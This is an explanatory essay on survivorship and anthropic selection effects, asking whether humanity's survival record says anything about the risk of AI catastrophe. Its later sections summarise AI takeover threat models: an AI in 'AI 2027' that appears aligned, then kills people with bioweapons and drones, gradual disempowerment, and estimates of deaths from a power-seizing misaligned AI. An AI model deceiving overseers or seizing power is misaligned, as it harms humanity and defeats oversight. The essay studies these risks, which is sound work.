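# Would an AI catastrophe leave anyone to observe it? Survival, selection effects and who counts as an observer

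## The argument from survival, and how survivors' records can mislead

Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, including several that well-informed people expected to end civilization. Some writers take this record as a reason to think it will survive artificial intelligence too. A common reply is that the record could not have looked any different, because if an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to write it down. A bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them is called an observation selection effect. Philosophers and cosmologists developed the theory of these effects to study other questions, such as how common life is in the universe and how often asteroids strike. The theory is harder to apply to AI, because an AI catastrophe might leave humans alive but powerless, or leave the AI systems running, and in either case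 there may still be someone to observe the outcome.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, argues for optimism by listing failed alarms. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, but armies in the Second World War almost never used chemical weapons. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations, saw the world moving "ineluctably towards a third world war", which has not happened. Mueller adds to the list the current fear that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. To explain why feared catastrophes can be avoided, he agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, made a similar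 case a day earlier. Both wrote during a month of loud warnings. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, lists several, including an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, of a more than 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years.

The argument from survival, in its simplest form, is that many dangerous technologies have come along and none has ended humanity, so the chance that any one of them will, AI included, must be low. To see how much this could prove, suppose humanity has survived ten dangerous technologies, each with the same independent chance of ending it. The probability of surviving all ten would be about 0.1 percent if that chance were 1 in 2, 35 percent if it were 1 in 10, and 90 percent if it were 1 in 100. Each of these figures is a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence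 is if a given hypothesis is true, and evidence favours the hypothesis with the higher likelihood. Taken at face value, then, the record is very strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 2 per technology, but it favours 1 in 100 over 1 in 10 by a factor of only about 2.6. So even before any objections, the argument works better against people who think doom nearly certain than against people who put it at 10 percent. Mueller half concedes this when he jokes that, if everyone is still here in a decade, the alarmists can declare themselves 90 percent right.

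The reply would remove even that factor of 2.6. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, gives a clear version. It answers Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world, or its upheaval by gods, and that as far as anyone knows they have always been wrong. The post considers replying that today's arguments are better than those of earlier doomsday preachers, but prefers to answer that whoever estimates the risk has to exist to do it, so a past full of failed predictions is the only kind anyone could find. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* criticises the bluntest form of the reply, which holds that surviving the Cold War is no evidence of anything, because even if humanity had blown itself up in 99 percent of possible worlds, you would still find yourself in one where it had not. If the same reasoning applies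 to the ten technologies, every survivor sees ten survivals whatever the risk was. The likelihood of that record is then 100 percent under every hypothesis, so it cannot favour one over another.

### The net and the centenarians

The standard illustration of a selection effect is a fishing net, which Bostrom (2002) takes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject. You catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. This is good evidence that the pond holds few small fish if your net sampled the pond at random. But if the net can't hold anything shorter than six inches, the catch doesn't show this, because you would have caught the same hundred big fish even if the pond were full of minnows.

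Here the filter is a piece of equipment, whereas in an observation selection effect it is the need for somebody to exist and have the data. Bostrom's example is the discovery that intelligent life evolved on Earth. This does not show that such life evolves easily on planets like ours, because however rare it is, anyone who asks the question will trace their origin to a planet where it happened. Asking intelligent aliens throughout the cosmos would not help, because they would all give the same answer. Bostrom adds that finding intelligent life here would still count against the hypothesis that it was unlikely to arise anywhere.

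A list of alarms that came to nothing, like Mueller's, also leaves out the warnings that proved right. This is a more ordinary problem than an observation selection effect, though the two are easily confused. Bostrom quotes Francis Bacon's story of a man in a temple looking at a picture of sailors who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. The man asked where he could see the ones who made vows and drowned. Bostrom does not count this as an observation selection effect, since people ashore could have noticed that the sailors were missing. Similarly, anyone can look up the warnings that proved right, but no amount of research will turn up a past human extinction.

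The second case comes from the philosopher Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. He seeks out ten people who follow it and have reached the age of 100, and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns next to nothing from this, because he looked only for centenarians and would presumably have found some even if the diet were quite unhealthy. He risks survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the survivors of something as typical of everyone who went through it.

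Thomas then changes the details of both cases, which reverses both conclusions. Suppose David had picked his ten people at random when they were young, and all ten reached 100. If, say, one person in fifty normally lives that long, the chance of this is about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>, and David has excellent evidence for the diet. Or suppose Sarah, the woman with the net, knows that its makers designed it to catch every fish in this pond. Then the six-inch holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

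So "we could not have seen anything else" does not settle the matter by itself, because it also matters what the person knows about how the sample came about. Much of the dispute over human survival is about whether humanity is more like David's recruited centenarians or the ten young people he picked at random. Thomas points out that neither is an exact match.

### Observers, and how to count them

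An observer here is anything that can look back and reason from its own record. The exact test is disputed, even for humans. In *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, the cosmologists Trotta and Starkman ask whether future generations count as separate observers, given that they inherit our findings, or whether a whole civilization might be a single collective observer. The answers determine the reference class, the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw. The choice of reference class can greatly change a result. Others had claimed to explain the measured energy density of empty space by weighting possible universes by how many galaxies they form. Trotta and Starkman weight them by how many observations they permit, and find that a value as large as the measured one has a probability of about 9 in a million.

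Two rules compete to turn this counting into probabilities.

Under Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of all the actual observers in your reference class. A refined version counts observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole lives. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, explains why one might prefer this version. A mind that lasts a fraction of a second has far less experience than one that lasts 80 years, so it seems odd to give them equal weight.

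The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the further claim that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In practice, people combine it with the sampling rule: they weight each hypothesis by its number of observers, then reason as if they were a random one of those observers.

A simple example, modelled on those in the online introduction *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, shows how the two differ. A fair coin decides whether a world contains 10 people or 100. Each person wakes in a numbered room, with the number hidden behind a curtain, and knows the whole set-up. If you are one of these people, how likely is it that your world contains only 10?

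| Probability of the 10-person world | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you look behind the curtain | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| After you see that you are in room 7 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, you learn nothing from waking up, since somebody wakes up in both worlds, and your probability for each stays at 1/2. But a random person has a 1 in 10 chance of being in room 7 in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one, so seeing that you are in room 7 makes the small world ten times as probable as the large one. Under SIA, you first weight the small and large worlds 10 to 100, which puts the small one at 1/11. Seeing the number 7 then favours the small world by the same factor of ten, so the two effects cancel and you return to 1/2.

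Applied to human history instead of rooms, SSA produces the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than one would otherwise think. In *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of his book, Bostrom starts with a 5 percent chance that the total number of humans who will ever live is 200 billion and a 95 percent chance that it is 200 trillion. About 60 billion people had been born by the start of this century. Treating a birth rank of about 60 billion like a room number raises the probability of the smaller total from 5 percent to about 98 percent. Bostrom thinks the argument fails, though not for any simple reason. Adding SIA cancels the shift toward the smaller total, for the same reason that the table's last entry is 1/2.

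SSA's answer also depends on whether your reference class includes non-human minds. Suppose the large world instead holds 10 people and 90 chimpanzees, and you wake up and find that you are human. If chimpanzees are outside your reference class, SSA keeps the probability of the small world at 1/2. If they are inside it, you were certain to be human in the small world but had only a 1 in 10 chance in the large one, so SSA raises the probability of the small world to 10/11. SIA gives 1/2 either way, because the extra weight that the chimpanzees bring to the large world exactly offsets the lower chance of being one of its humans. This independence from the reference class is SIA's main attraction, but its main weakness is that nobody has given a very convincing reason why merely existing should favour worlds with more observers.

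### Three ways an AI catastrophe could end

People who talk about AI catastrophe often have different endings in mind, and the endings differ in who is left.

One possible outcome is that no minds survive. For example, someone might use AI to build a pathogen that kills everybody, and the data centres would then fail without anyone to maintain them.

Another is a takeover that kills all humans and leaves successor AI, meaning AI systems that keep operating afterwards. The best-known example is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes the passage in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the few survivors. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes one more line, in which robots scan the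 victims' brains and store copies for study or revival. A stored copy observes nothing, but reviving it would presumably create an observer, so the absence of human minds might be temporary in this story.

Another possible outcome is disempowerment, in which humans survive but can no longer steer their future. An AI takeover, where AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, can end in either disempowerment or extinction.

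Published estimates tend to combine these outcomes. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figure doesn't show how much of that probability is for outcomes in which people survive. Hubinger's estimate is for human extinction specifically, but it doesn't specify whether any AI survives.

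Karlin states the usual reply to the argument from survival in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*. An event leaves no trace for observers, he writes, if it kills all the present ones and prevents future ones from emerging. Extinction with no minds left meets both conditions. Disempowerment meets neither, since billions of people could look back and see what had gone wrong. A takeover that leaves AI systems but no humans is harder to classify. Karlin speaks of "human observers", and if only humans count, the reply covers this case. But Bostrom insists that "anthropic" is a misnomer and that the reasoning concerns observers in general, not just humans. If successor AI systems qualify as observers, the reply does not, at first sight, apply.

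### Two records

"We have survived so far" can refer to the record of earlier technologies, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, or to the record of AI itself, which people have built and used for some years without a catastrophe. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer uses both records in *The death of humanity* (2026), in a single argument that is mostly about jobs. He writes that US unemployment is still around 4.3 to 4.5 percent, thirteen years into the AI revolution by his count, and that cars, printing and electric light all created more work than they destroyed. Combining the two records does little harm when the subject is jobs, because people would have survived mass unemployment and been able to report it, so neither record has a selection problem.

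If a nuclear war had killed everyone in the 1960s, there would have been no successor AI to study the ruins. The reply that survivors' records can mislead is therefore strongest against the record of earlier technologies. That record is also indirect evidence, and it bears on AI only so far as AI resembles a bomb or a printing press in the relevant ways. The reply is much weaker against AI's own record, which is direct evidence, because several of the feared outcomes would have left humans or machines to see them.

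But AI's record is short, and it comes from systems less capable than the ones in the forecasts. It could also mislead even if no observers were missing. In *AI 2027*, as Pinker summarises it, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" and delivers cures for most diseases and an end to poverty before it kills anyone. Everybody is alive to see those good years, but one would expect to see the same if the AI were safe. In that scenario, a calm record is almost no evidence of safety, even just before the catastrophe.

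## The case that our survival says little about the risk

People who reply that survivors could not have seen anything but survival usually give no numbers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculated the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. They asked how far the traces of past eruptions in the ground could mislead someone estimating how often such eruptions happen, given that a slightly worse one might have left nobody to look for the traces.

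### A model with two numbers

P is the probability that the eruption happens during some stretch of the past, such as a million years. Q, the survival probability, is the chance that observers remain after the eruption. In the model, observers are certain to remain if there is no eruption.

Observers can therefore exist today in two ways. Either the eruption never came, which has probability 1 − P, or it came and they lived through it, which has probability P × Q. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, then gives the probability that the eruption happened, given that somebody is here to ask:

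Probability of a past eruption, given survivors = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This can never be higher than P. To see by how much it falls short, take the paper's own values, P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and picture 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption strikes 500 of them, and 50 of those keep their observers. The other 500 have no eruption and all keep theirs. So 550 planets have somebody to study the rocks, and only 50 of those, about 9 percent, have the eruption in their past. The true chance was 50 percent. Dividing the true chance by the apparent one gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

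Overconfidence = P ÷ [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Here it is 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5, and they conclude that the eruption is 5.5 times as probable as one would estimate from the record.

A longer record does not correct the underestimate. Over ten periods of a million years, with the same P and Q in each, the eruption would happen five times on average if nothing cut the history short. Observers still present at the end would find an average of 0.9 eruptions in their planet's record.

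Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already published the formula and the figure of 5.5, and explained why they make the past a poor guide to the future. Even if we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, we cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have prevented us from being here today. The disputed step is the one from what survivors find on average to what you should believe. Thomas objects that it neglects a base rate, which is how rarely a high-risk world has any survivors.

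If P stays at 0.5, the overconfidence grows quickly as the catastrophe gets deadlier:

| Survival probability Q | Surviving planets with the eruption in their past | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 500.5 |
| 0 | none | no finite value |

It is also larger for rare events than for common ones. When Q is 0.1, it is 1.9 if P is 0.9 and 9.9 if P is 0.01.

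The bottom row of the table matters most for the argument from survival. When Q = 0, survivors find no record of an eruption, whatever P is. Observers would remain on 990 of the 1,000 planets if P were 0.01 and on only 10 if P were 0.99, but their records would look the same in both cases. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. The ten dangerous technologies in the argument from survival belong in this row if a disaster with any of them would have left no observers.

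The "anthropic shadow" of the paper's title is the set of past catastrophes that we could not find in our record because they would have prevented our existence. People also use the phrase for the underestimate of risk that is supposed to follow. Whether a catastrophe falls in the shadow depends on its date as well as its severity. The asteroid that struck 65 million years ago left time for observers to evolve, but an impactor 100 kilometres wide striking within the last million years would not have. Nobody would be here to find its crater, so on this view the absence of such a crater does not show that such objects are rare.

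### Vacuum decay, where nobody could survive

Ćirković and colleagues use vacuum decay as a pure case of Q = 0. In some physical theories, empty space may not be in its most stable state. If a small region dropped into a more stable state, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists have asked whether a particle collider could trigger this. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that it almost certainly could not, because cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than any collider would reach in the near future, and both are still here after about 4.5 billion years.

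According to Ćirković and colleagues, the survival of the Earth and the Moon gives no reassurance, since nobody could have found them missing. They make the same criticism of the 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest accelerator. They accept another part of the argument, that collisions of this kind happen far more often in nature than in any accelerator. Colliders therefore add very little to the natural risk, but we can't infer the size of that risk from our survival.

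In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered the possibility that vacuum decay might sterilize a typical neighbourhood of the universe every 10,000 years. Our being alive would not seem to rule this out, because we might just have been extremely lucky. They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. Such evidence is easy to find for some hazards. If planets tended to collapse into black holes, this could have happened to Mercury or Neptune without killing anyone on Earth, and it hasn't. Evidence about vacuum decay is harder to find, because the destruction travels as fast as the light that would warn us of it.

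Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation to estimate how often catastrophes such as vacuum decay happen. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late in the history of the universe, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this date and estimates of when habitable planets form, they calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

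In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that the calculation works only for catastrophes that could both prevent planets from forming and destroy existing ones. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If asteroids arrive at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so Earth's late formation is no evidence of how often they arrive. This objection applies less to vacuum decay than to most hazards, because no planet like ours could form in a region that had already decayed.

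Even people who accept the correction in its strongest form can learn about the risk. They can't use their own survival as evidence, so they need evidence that would exist whether or not they had been lucky.

### Which hazards meet the conditions

Ćirković and colleagues don't think that the shadow distorts every estimate of risk. They give three conditions:

1. The hazard could have destroyed our species or its predecessors.
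2. Its probability is sufficiently uncertain.
3. People estimate its frequency largely from records on Earth.

They consider supervolcanoes perhaps the best example. Scientists suspect that supervolcanic eruptions other than Toba triggered the extinction 251 million years ago that killed up to 96 percent of the Earth's species, not counting bacteria. Asteroids are a less clear case, because astronomers now count the dangerous ones directly with telescopes. The risk of a collision with a black hole fails the third condition. We could not estimate the chance of one tomorrow from even a complete history of the Earth, but we could from a survey of the nearby part of the galaxy, which does not depend on our having been lucky.

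The paper offers much less on man-made hazards. It lists AI among existential risks, alongside nuclear war, biological accidents and nanotechnology, but concentrates on natural hazards and never models AI risk. According to the paper, it is generally difficult to learn about man-made hazards from the statistics of deep history, except for collider accidents, because the same collisions also happen in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom similarly caution that their own result does not in general apply to disasters that become possible only once someone develops a certain technology.

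AI certainly meets the first of the three conditions, since its risk is uncertain. It is doubtful that AI meets the second, at least for most of its history, because the systems of ten years ago plainly could not have destroyed our species. A forecast that puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent fails the third, because it rests on views about what future systems will be able to do and how well people will control them, rather than on a count of past AI catastrophes. There is no observed frequency for the anthropic shadow to distort, so it would make no sense to multiply the 10 percent by 5.5. Mueller's list of failed alarms does meet the third condition, since it is drawn only from the record on Earth. The correction can take away the comfort that people draw from such a list, but it gives them no new reason to fear AI.

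The paper's definition of existential risk is also broader than its formula. The definition covers outcomes that annihilate intelligent life from Earth and those that "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", but Q only tracks survival. Disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe under the definition, but people would survive it, so Q would be close to 1 and the formula would correct almost nothing.

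A takeover that kills all humans but leaves successor AI is a bigger problem for the model because it makes Q ambiguous. The paper introduces Q as the probability of human survival, which would be 0 in this case. But the evidence it uses in Bayes's theorem is "our existence as intelligent observers", and if AI systems can be intelligent observers, the relevant probability might be close to 1. Ćirković wrote in 2007 that the observers need not be human. He was presumably not thinking of machines, since he was discussing which catastrophes in Earth's past would have allowed intelligent life to evolve by now, but his formula doesn't exclude them. The ambiguity doesn't matter for volcanoes, because an eruption that killed every human would not leave a civilization of machines behind. For an AI takeover, it can matter a great deal, because the correction is unlimited if Q is 0 and very small if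 Q is close to 1.

We can't determine the value of Q from the record either. Ćirković and colleagues sketch a longer version of the model, with a series of possible disasters of unknown deadliness. Each disaster that observers find in their past is evidence that disasters of this type are survivable. If they find none, they learn nothing about how deadly one would be. There has been no AI takeover so far, and by this reasoning that gives us no evidence about whether one would leave anyone alive.

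### From volcanoes to bombs and AI

Later writers have applied the idea to technology anyway, usually without the formula. The blog post *we live in the luckiest timeline* (2025) reproduces lists of 42 nuclear close calls and 57 laboratory accidents, including an American nuclear alarm set off by the rising moon in 1960 and a British laboratory's accidental shipment of live anthrax in 2012. The post concludes that we can learn "basically zero" about the probability of existential risks from having survived, because the world would look the same whether humanity had been 1-in-a-hundred lucky or 1-in-a-trillion lucky. It adds that we therefore can't really say how well governments handle disasters on this scale. That would undercut Mueller's hope that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, at least so far as the hope rests on nuclear treaties and laboratory precautions.

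A commenter objected that none of these incidents would have ended humanity, because a single bomb kills a few hundred thousand people at most, many warheads were aimed at rural military sites, and it is very hard to make a pathogen that reaches every isolated population. They thought no nuclear incident would have killed more than a quarter of the world's people. The post's author replied that the bias does not require total extinction, because a world that has lost some of its people has fewer observers. This is correct if one reasons as a random observer, but the effect is small, since losing a quarter of all observers can distort the odds by a third at most. The commenter added that anyone who makes this adjustment for wars that never happened should also consider the two world wars, which did happen and which survivors remember.

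The lists of near misses are a problem for the claim that we learn nothing. People can count near misses because, unlike extinctions, they leave witnesses. A world where nuclear alarms go off every year looks different from one where they never do, even if both have survived. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022), which defends the anthropic shadow, suggests using the frequency of near misses to estimate the shadow's strength. That frequency is still usable evidence after correcting for our survival, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, since someone has to judge how close each incident came to disaster.

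The blog post that answered Ryan Briggs extends the claim of Ćirković and colleagues about asteroids and supervolcanoes to everyone who has ever predicted the end of the world. By that reasoning, doomsday preachers might, for all we know, be very good at predicting it.

One commenter on that post found the anthropic shadow a weak argument for asteroids, supervolcanoes and arguably nuclear weapons, because as far as scientists can tell there have been few near misses with total extinction, if any. The commenter then proposed a way to repair the argument, but later worried that it was "too clever". If observers much like us lived with a far higher background risk and were still alive, their history would look much like ours, with the same series of apocalypses that didn't happen. The commenter concluded that such a history can't be strong evidence about a new kind of apocalypse, which an AI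 catastrophe would be.

The repair improves the argument because it no longer needs any particular past event to have been a narrow escape, and it addresses the inference the optimist actually makes, from old alarms to a new one. But it only works for predictions that would have left nobody to check them if they had come true. Many of the alarms on Mueller's list were not like that. If the Second World War had destroyed European civilization, as people had feared, plenty of survivors in Europe and elsewhere could have confirmed it. The failure of that prediction is ordinary evidence that such warnings can be exaggerated, and no selection effect removes that evidence. The repair works better for an all-out nuclear war, but only if such a war would have killed everyone.

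Turchin tries to connect natural hazards to human ones in another way. Suppose some natural process sterilizes planets like Earth with a half-life of 100 million years. The chance that Earth would last 4.5 billion years is then 1 in 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 1 in 35 trillion. But having survived this long, we would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years, which is plenty of time to settle other planets. So a hidden natural hazard is not much of a threat if people leave it alone. The danger, in Turchin's view, is that pressure may have been building up all this time, as in an overinflated balloon, and that a small but unprecedented human action could release it. His main example is runaway global warming, and he also mentions collider experiments and nuclear war. AI does not fit this pattern well, because an AI takeover would come from systems that people build, and there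 is no obvious natural pressure, built up over billions of years, for those systems to release.

Karlin applies the shadow to the future instead of the past. He supposes that a world that survives the arrival of advanced AI will go on to contain an enormous number of observer-moments, including memories or simulations of people alive today. If you are a random observer-moment, you are probably in such a world. But if advanced AI is also close and very hard to make safe, something has to keep the world from building it soon. Karlin therefore expects a catastrophe that delays AI without killing everyone, such as a war between the United States and China that destroys the supply of advanced chips. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute this use of the shadow, but assumes it is valid for the sake of the hypothesis.

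One commenter on the essay wrote that if a theory implies that we live under a kind of magical protection, the theory is probably wrong. Another, more sympathetic, thought that a five-year delay would be far too short to produce the required number of observers, and that the war would have to hold civilization at roughly its present level for about 1,000 years. Karlin's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the model he starts from. In Ćirković's explanation, having survived until today gives no protection against a catastrophe tomorrow, which is why relying on the record is supposed to be dangerous.

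### When the examples are the problem

A similar-sounding objection came up in 2023, in reply to the investor Marc Andreessen and to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Both had compared the fear of AI to earlier fears. Andreessen wrote about fire and the myth of Prometheus. In a public debate, LeCun cited Socrates's opposition to writing, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and the fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

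Critics called this survivorship bias, because every example is a technology that turned out to be safe. Such lists never include airships, which some people correctly warned were too dangerous for mass transport, or the food additives that turned out to cause cancer. The examples are evidence that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe, but not that AI will be one of them.

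One answer is that today's safe technologies were not safe at first. Engines often caught fire until engineers learned from the failures and added firewalls and extinguishers, and perhaps people can do the same with AI. This is a better argument than a list of past technologies, but it depends on whether AI's early failures will be small enough to learn from. We can't tell that from the history of trains and printing presses.

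The objection to LeCun's list has nearly the same name as the one in the 2010 paper, but the two are independent. If an AI takeover would leave every human alive, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would have almost nothing to correct, but the list would be as one-sided as before. If somebody compiled a complete list of technologies that people have warned about, including the airships and the additives, the objection to LeCun would no longer apply. But the list would still contain no technology that had killed everyone, and people would still disagree about whether that absence is evidence of anything.

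## Catastrophes that leave human survivors

If AI systems took control of every government tomorrow without killing anyone, billions of people would be alive to notice. If such takeovers were common, people would remember them. Nobody does, which is ordinary evidence that they are not common, just as it is evidence that earthquakes are rare in a town if no resident remembers one. The evidence may be weak because until recently no AI system could have taken over anything, but it is not weakened by a lack of surviving observers.

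The formula from the volcano example supports this. If 1,000 planets each have an even chance of an AI takeover, and people survive nine takeovers in ten, we would expect 500 takeovers, with survivors on 450 of those planets. Adding the 500 planets that had no takeover gives 950 planets with observers, of which 450, or 47 percent, have a takeover in their past. The true chance was 50 percent, so the survivors' records understate it only slightly.

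| Survival probability Q | Surviving planets with a takeover in their past | Overconfidence | How strongly a clean record favours a 1% risk over a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.5 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 47.4% | 1.06 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2.0 times |

The bias arises only because planets where nobody survives drop out of the sample. Fewer planets drop out as Q rises, and none do when Q is 1, so there is then no bias to correct. The overconfidence equals P + (1 − P)/Q, which can never exceed 1/Q. If people survive nine takeovers in ten, the true risk is at most 1.11 times the apparent risk, however rare takeovers are.

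The last column applies this to the argument from survival. It gives the probability that a survivor finds a record with no takeover in it, assuming, as defenders of the anthropic shadow do, that somebody has survived. When Q is 1, that probability is 99 percent if the risk was 1 percent, and 50 percent if the risk was 50 percent. A clean record therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of about two, the same as it would without any correction for selection effects. When Q is 0.1, survivors would probably find a clean record at either level of risk, so finding one is very weak evidence about which is right.

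### What counts as not surviving

Forecasts of AI "doom" often include outcomes in which some people survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), describes four ways humanity might escape destruction by AI. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or humanity could ban the research. If AI systems do become that powerful, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

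Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four bad outcomes over the next few thousand years. Extinction is the complete end of human life. In near-extinction, the population is drastically reduced over thousands of years. Loss of autonomy means that AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Loss of control means that AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count the first three, but not loss of control, as cases where humanity does not survive.

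In this sense, humanity can fail to survive while billions of people are still alive. The argument from survival, like Q, is about survival in the everyday sense. Someone who thinks our survival is no evidence about extinction can still treat the fact that humanity has never lost its autonomy as evidence about the risk of losing it.

How much of the risk from powerful AI systems would leave survivors depends on what those systems would do to people who got in their way. Cappelen and colleagues expect the systems' goals to conflict with ours. In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper, Rory Svarc replies that conflict does not entail destruction. He writes that nation states also have long-term goals that conflict with those of many people, and that this alone does not seriously challenge the view that they won't destroy humanity. He also argues that wanting power as a means to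 other ends does not imply wanting unlimited power. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Svarc makes no forecast, but if he is right, some of the conflicts that people fear would leave human observers.

### Losing control a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a conspicuous, violent takeover. Companies, governments and individuals hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and no AI system has to plot anything. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems have always needed people to do the work. Even a dictator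 needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and votes, strikes and purchases lose much of their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss the economy, culture and the state together because a loss in one can speed up losses in the others. One can also arrange their account by how bad things have become, and ask who is left at each stage and what they could know.

In the mildest stage, people lose relative influence in the economy. For over a century, about 60 percent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy today. As AI replaces workers, labour's share falls towards zero, though people may still get richer from investments or government payments. Everyone is alive at this stage and can look up the figures. But the usual measures, such as economic growth, would look excellent and could mask the loss of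 influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest new measures, including AI's own share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

People may then come to depend on AI for their understanding of the world. AI systems choose and summarise their news, write much of what they read, and act as their colleagues, therapists and romantic partners. Elections still take place, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Officials who want to review a decision may need another AI system to explain it. Everybody is alive, so Q is still 1. People may have more information than any earlier generation, but they struggle to check it without relying on the AI systems that supplied it.

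Kulveit and colleagues compare this stage to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The paper doesn't discuss what this implies about observers, but these peoples know what happened to them, which suggests that a group can lose most of its power and still remember having had it.

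In the worse stage, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets may stop supplying some necessities. The law becomes too complicated to follow without AI help, and a state with automated security forces can shut down protests before they have any effect. Kulveit and colleagues liken these people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Some people would presumably have died by this point. The rest would know they were poor and powerless but might not be able to work out why.

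The process could end in extinction, because people need resources to stay alive and might no longer be able to claim them. Until then, some people would still be alive, and they would have a long time to write about the decline. Whether this kind of catastrophe is hidden therefore depends on when someone looks for it. A person living halfway through it could find that labour's share of output had collapsed, but there may be no historians left to study it a thousand years later.

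### Estimates of who would be left

So far Q has been a number to choose freely, but a few people have tried to estimate it for AI. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers a scenario in which AI systems that had gone badly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die, on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be around 25 percent. He warns that the notes are "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

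The largest part of this risk comes from industrial expansion. AI systems that covered the Earth with factories and power plants might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for materials, killing people as a side effect. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually reach. An AI that cared about people only very slightly might therefore spare them, perhaps by moving them into a shelter. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. He adds about 5 percent for the takeover itself, in which killing people might be useful, and about 4 percent for AI systems that actively want people dead.

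A 25 percent chance of extinction means Q is 0.75. The overconfidence is then about 1.2 at P = 0.5, and at most 1.33 at any P. On these figures, the reply that survivors' records mislead is weak when applied to AI takeovers.

Greenblatt's survivors are not quite the same as observers. Some of them might be digital, because he does not count people as dead if AI systems copy their minds into computers with their consent. He also counts people as dead if AI systems change them drastically against their will, even though an observer would remain.

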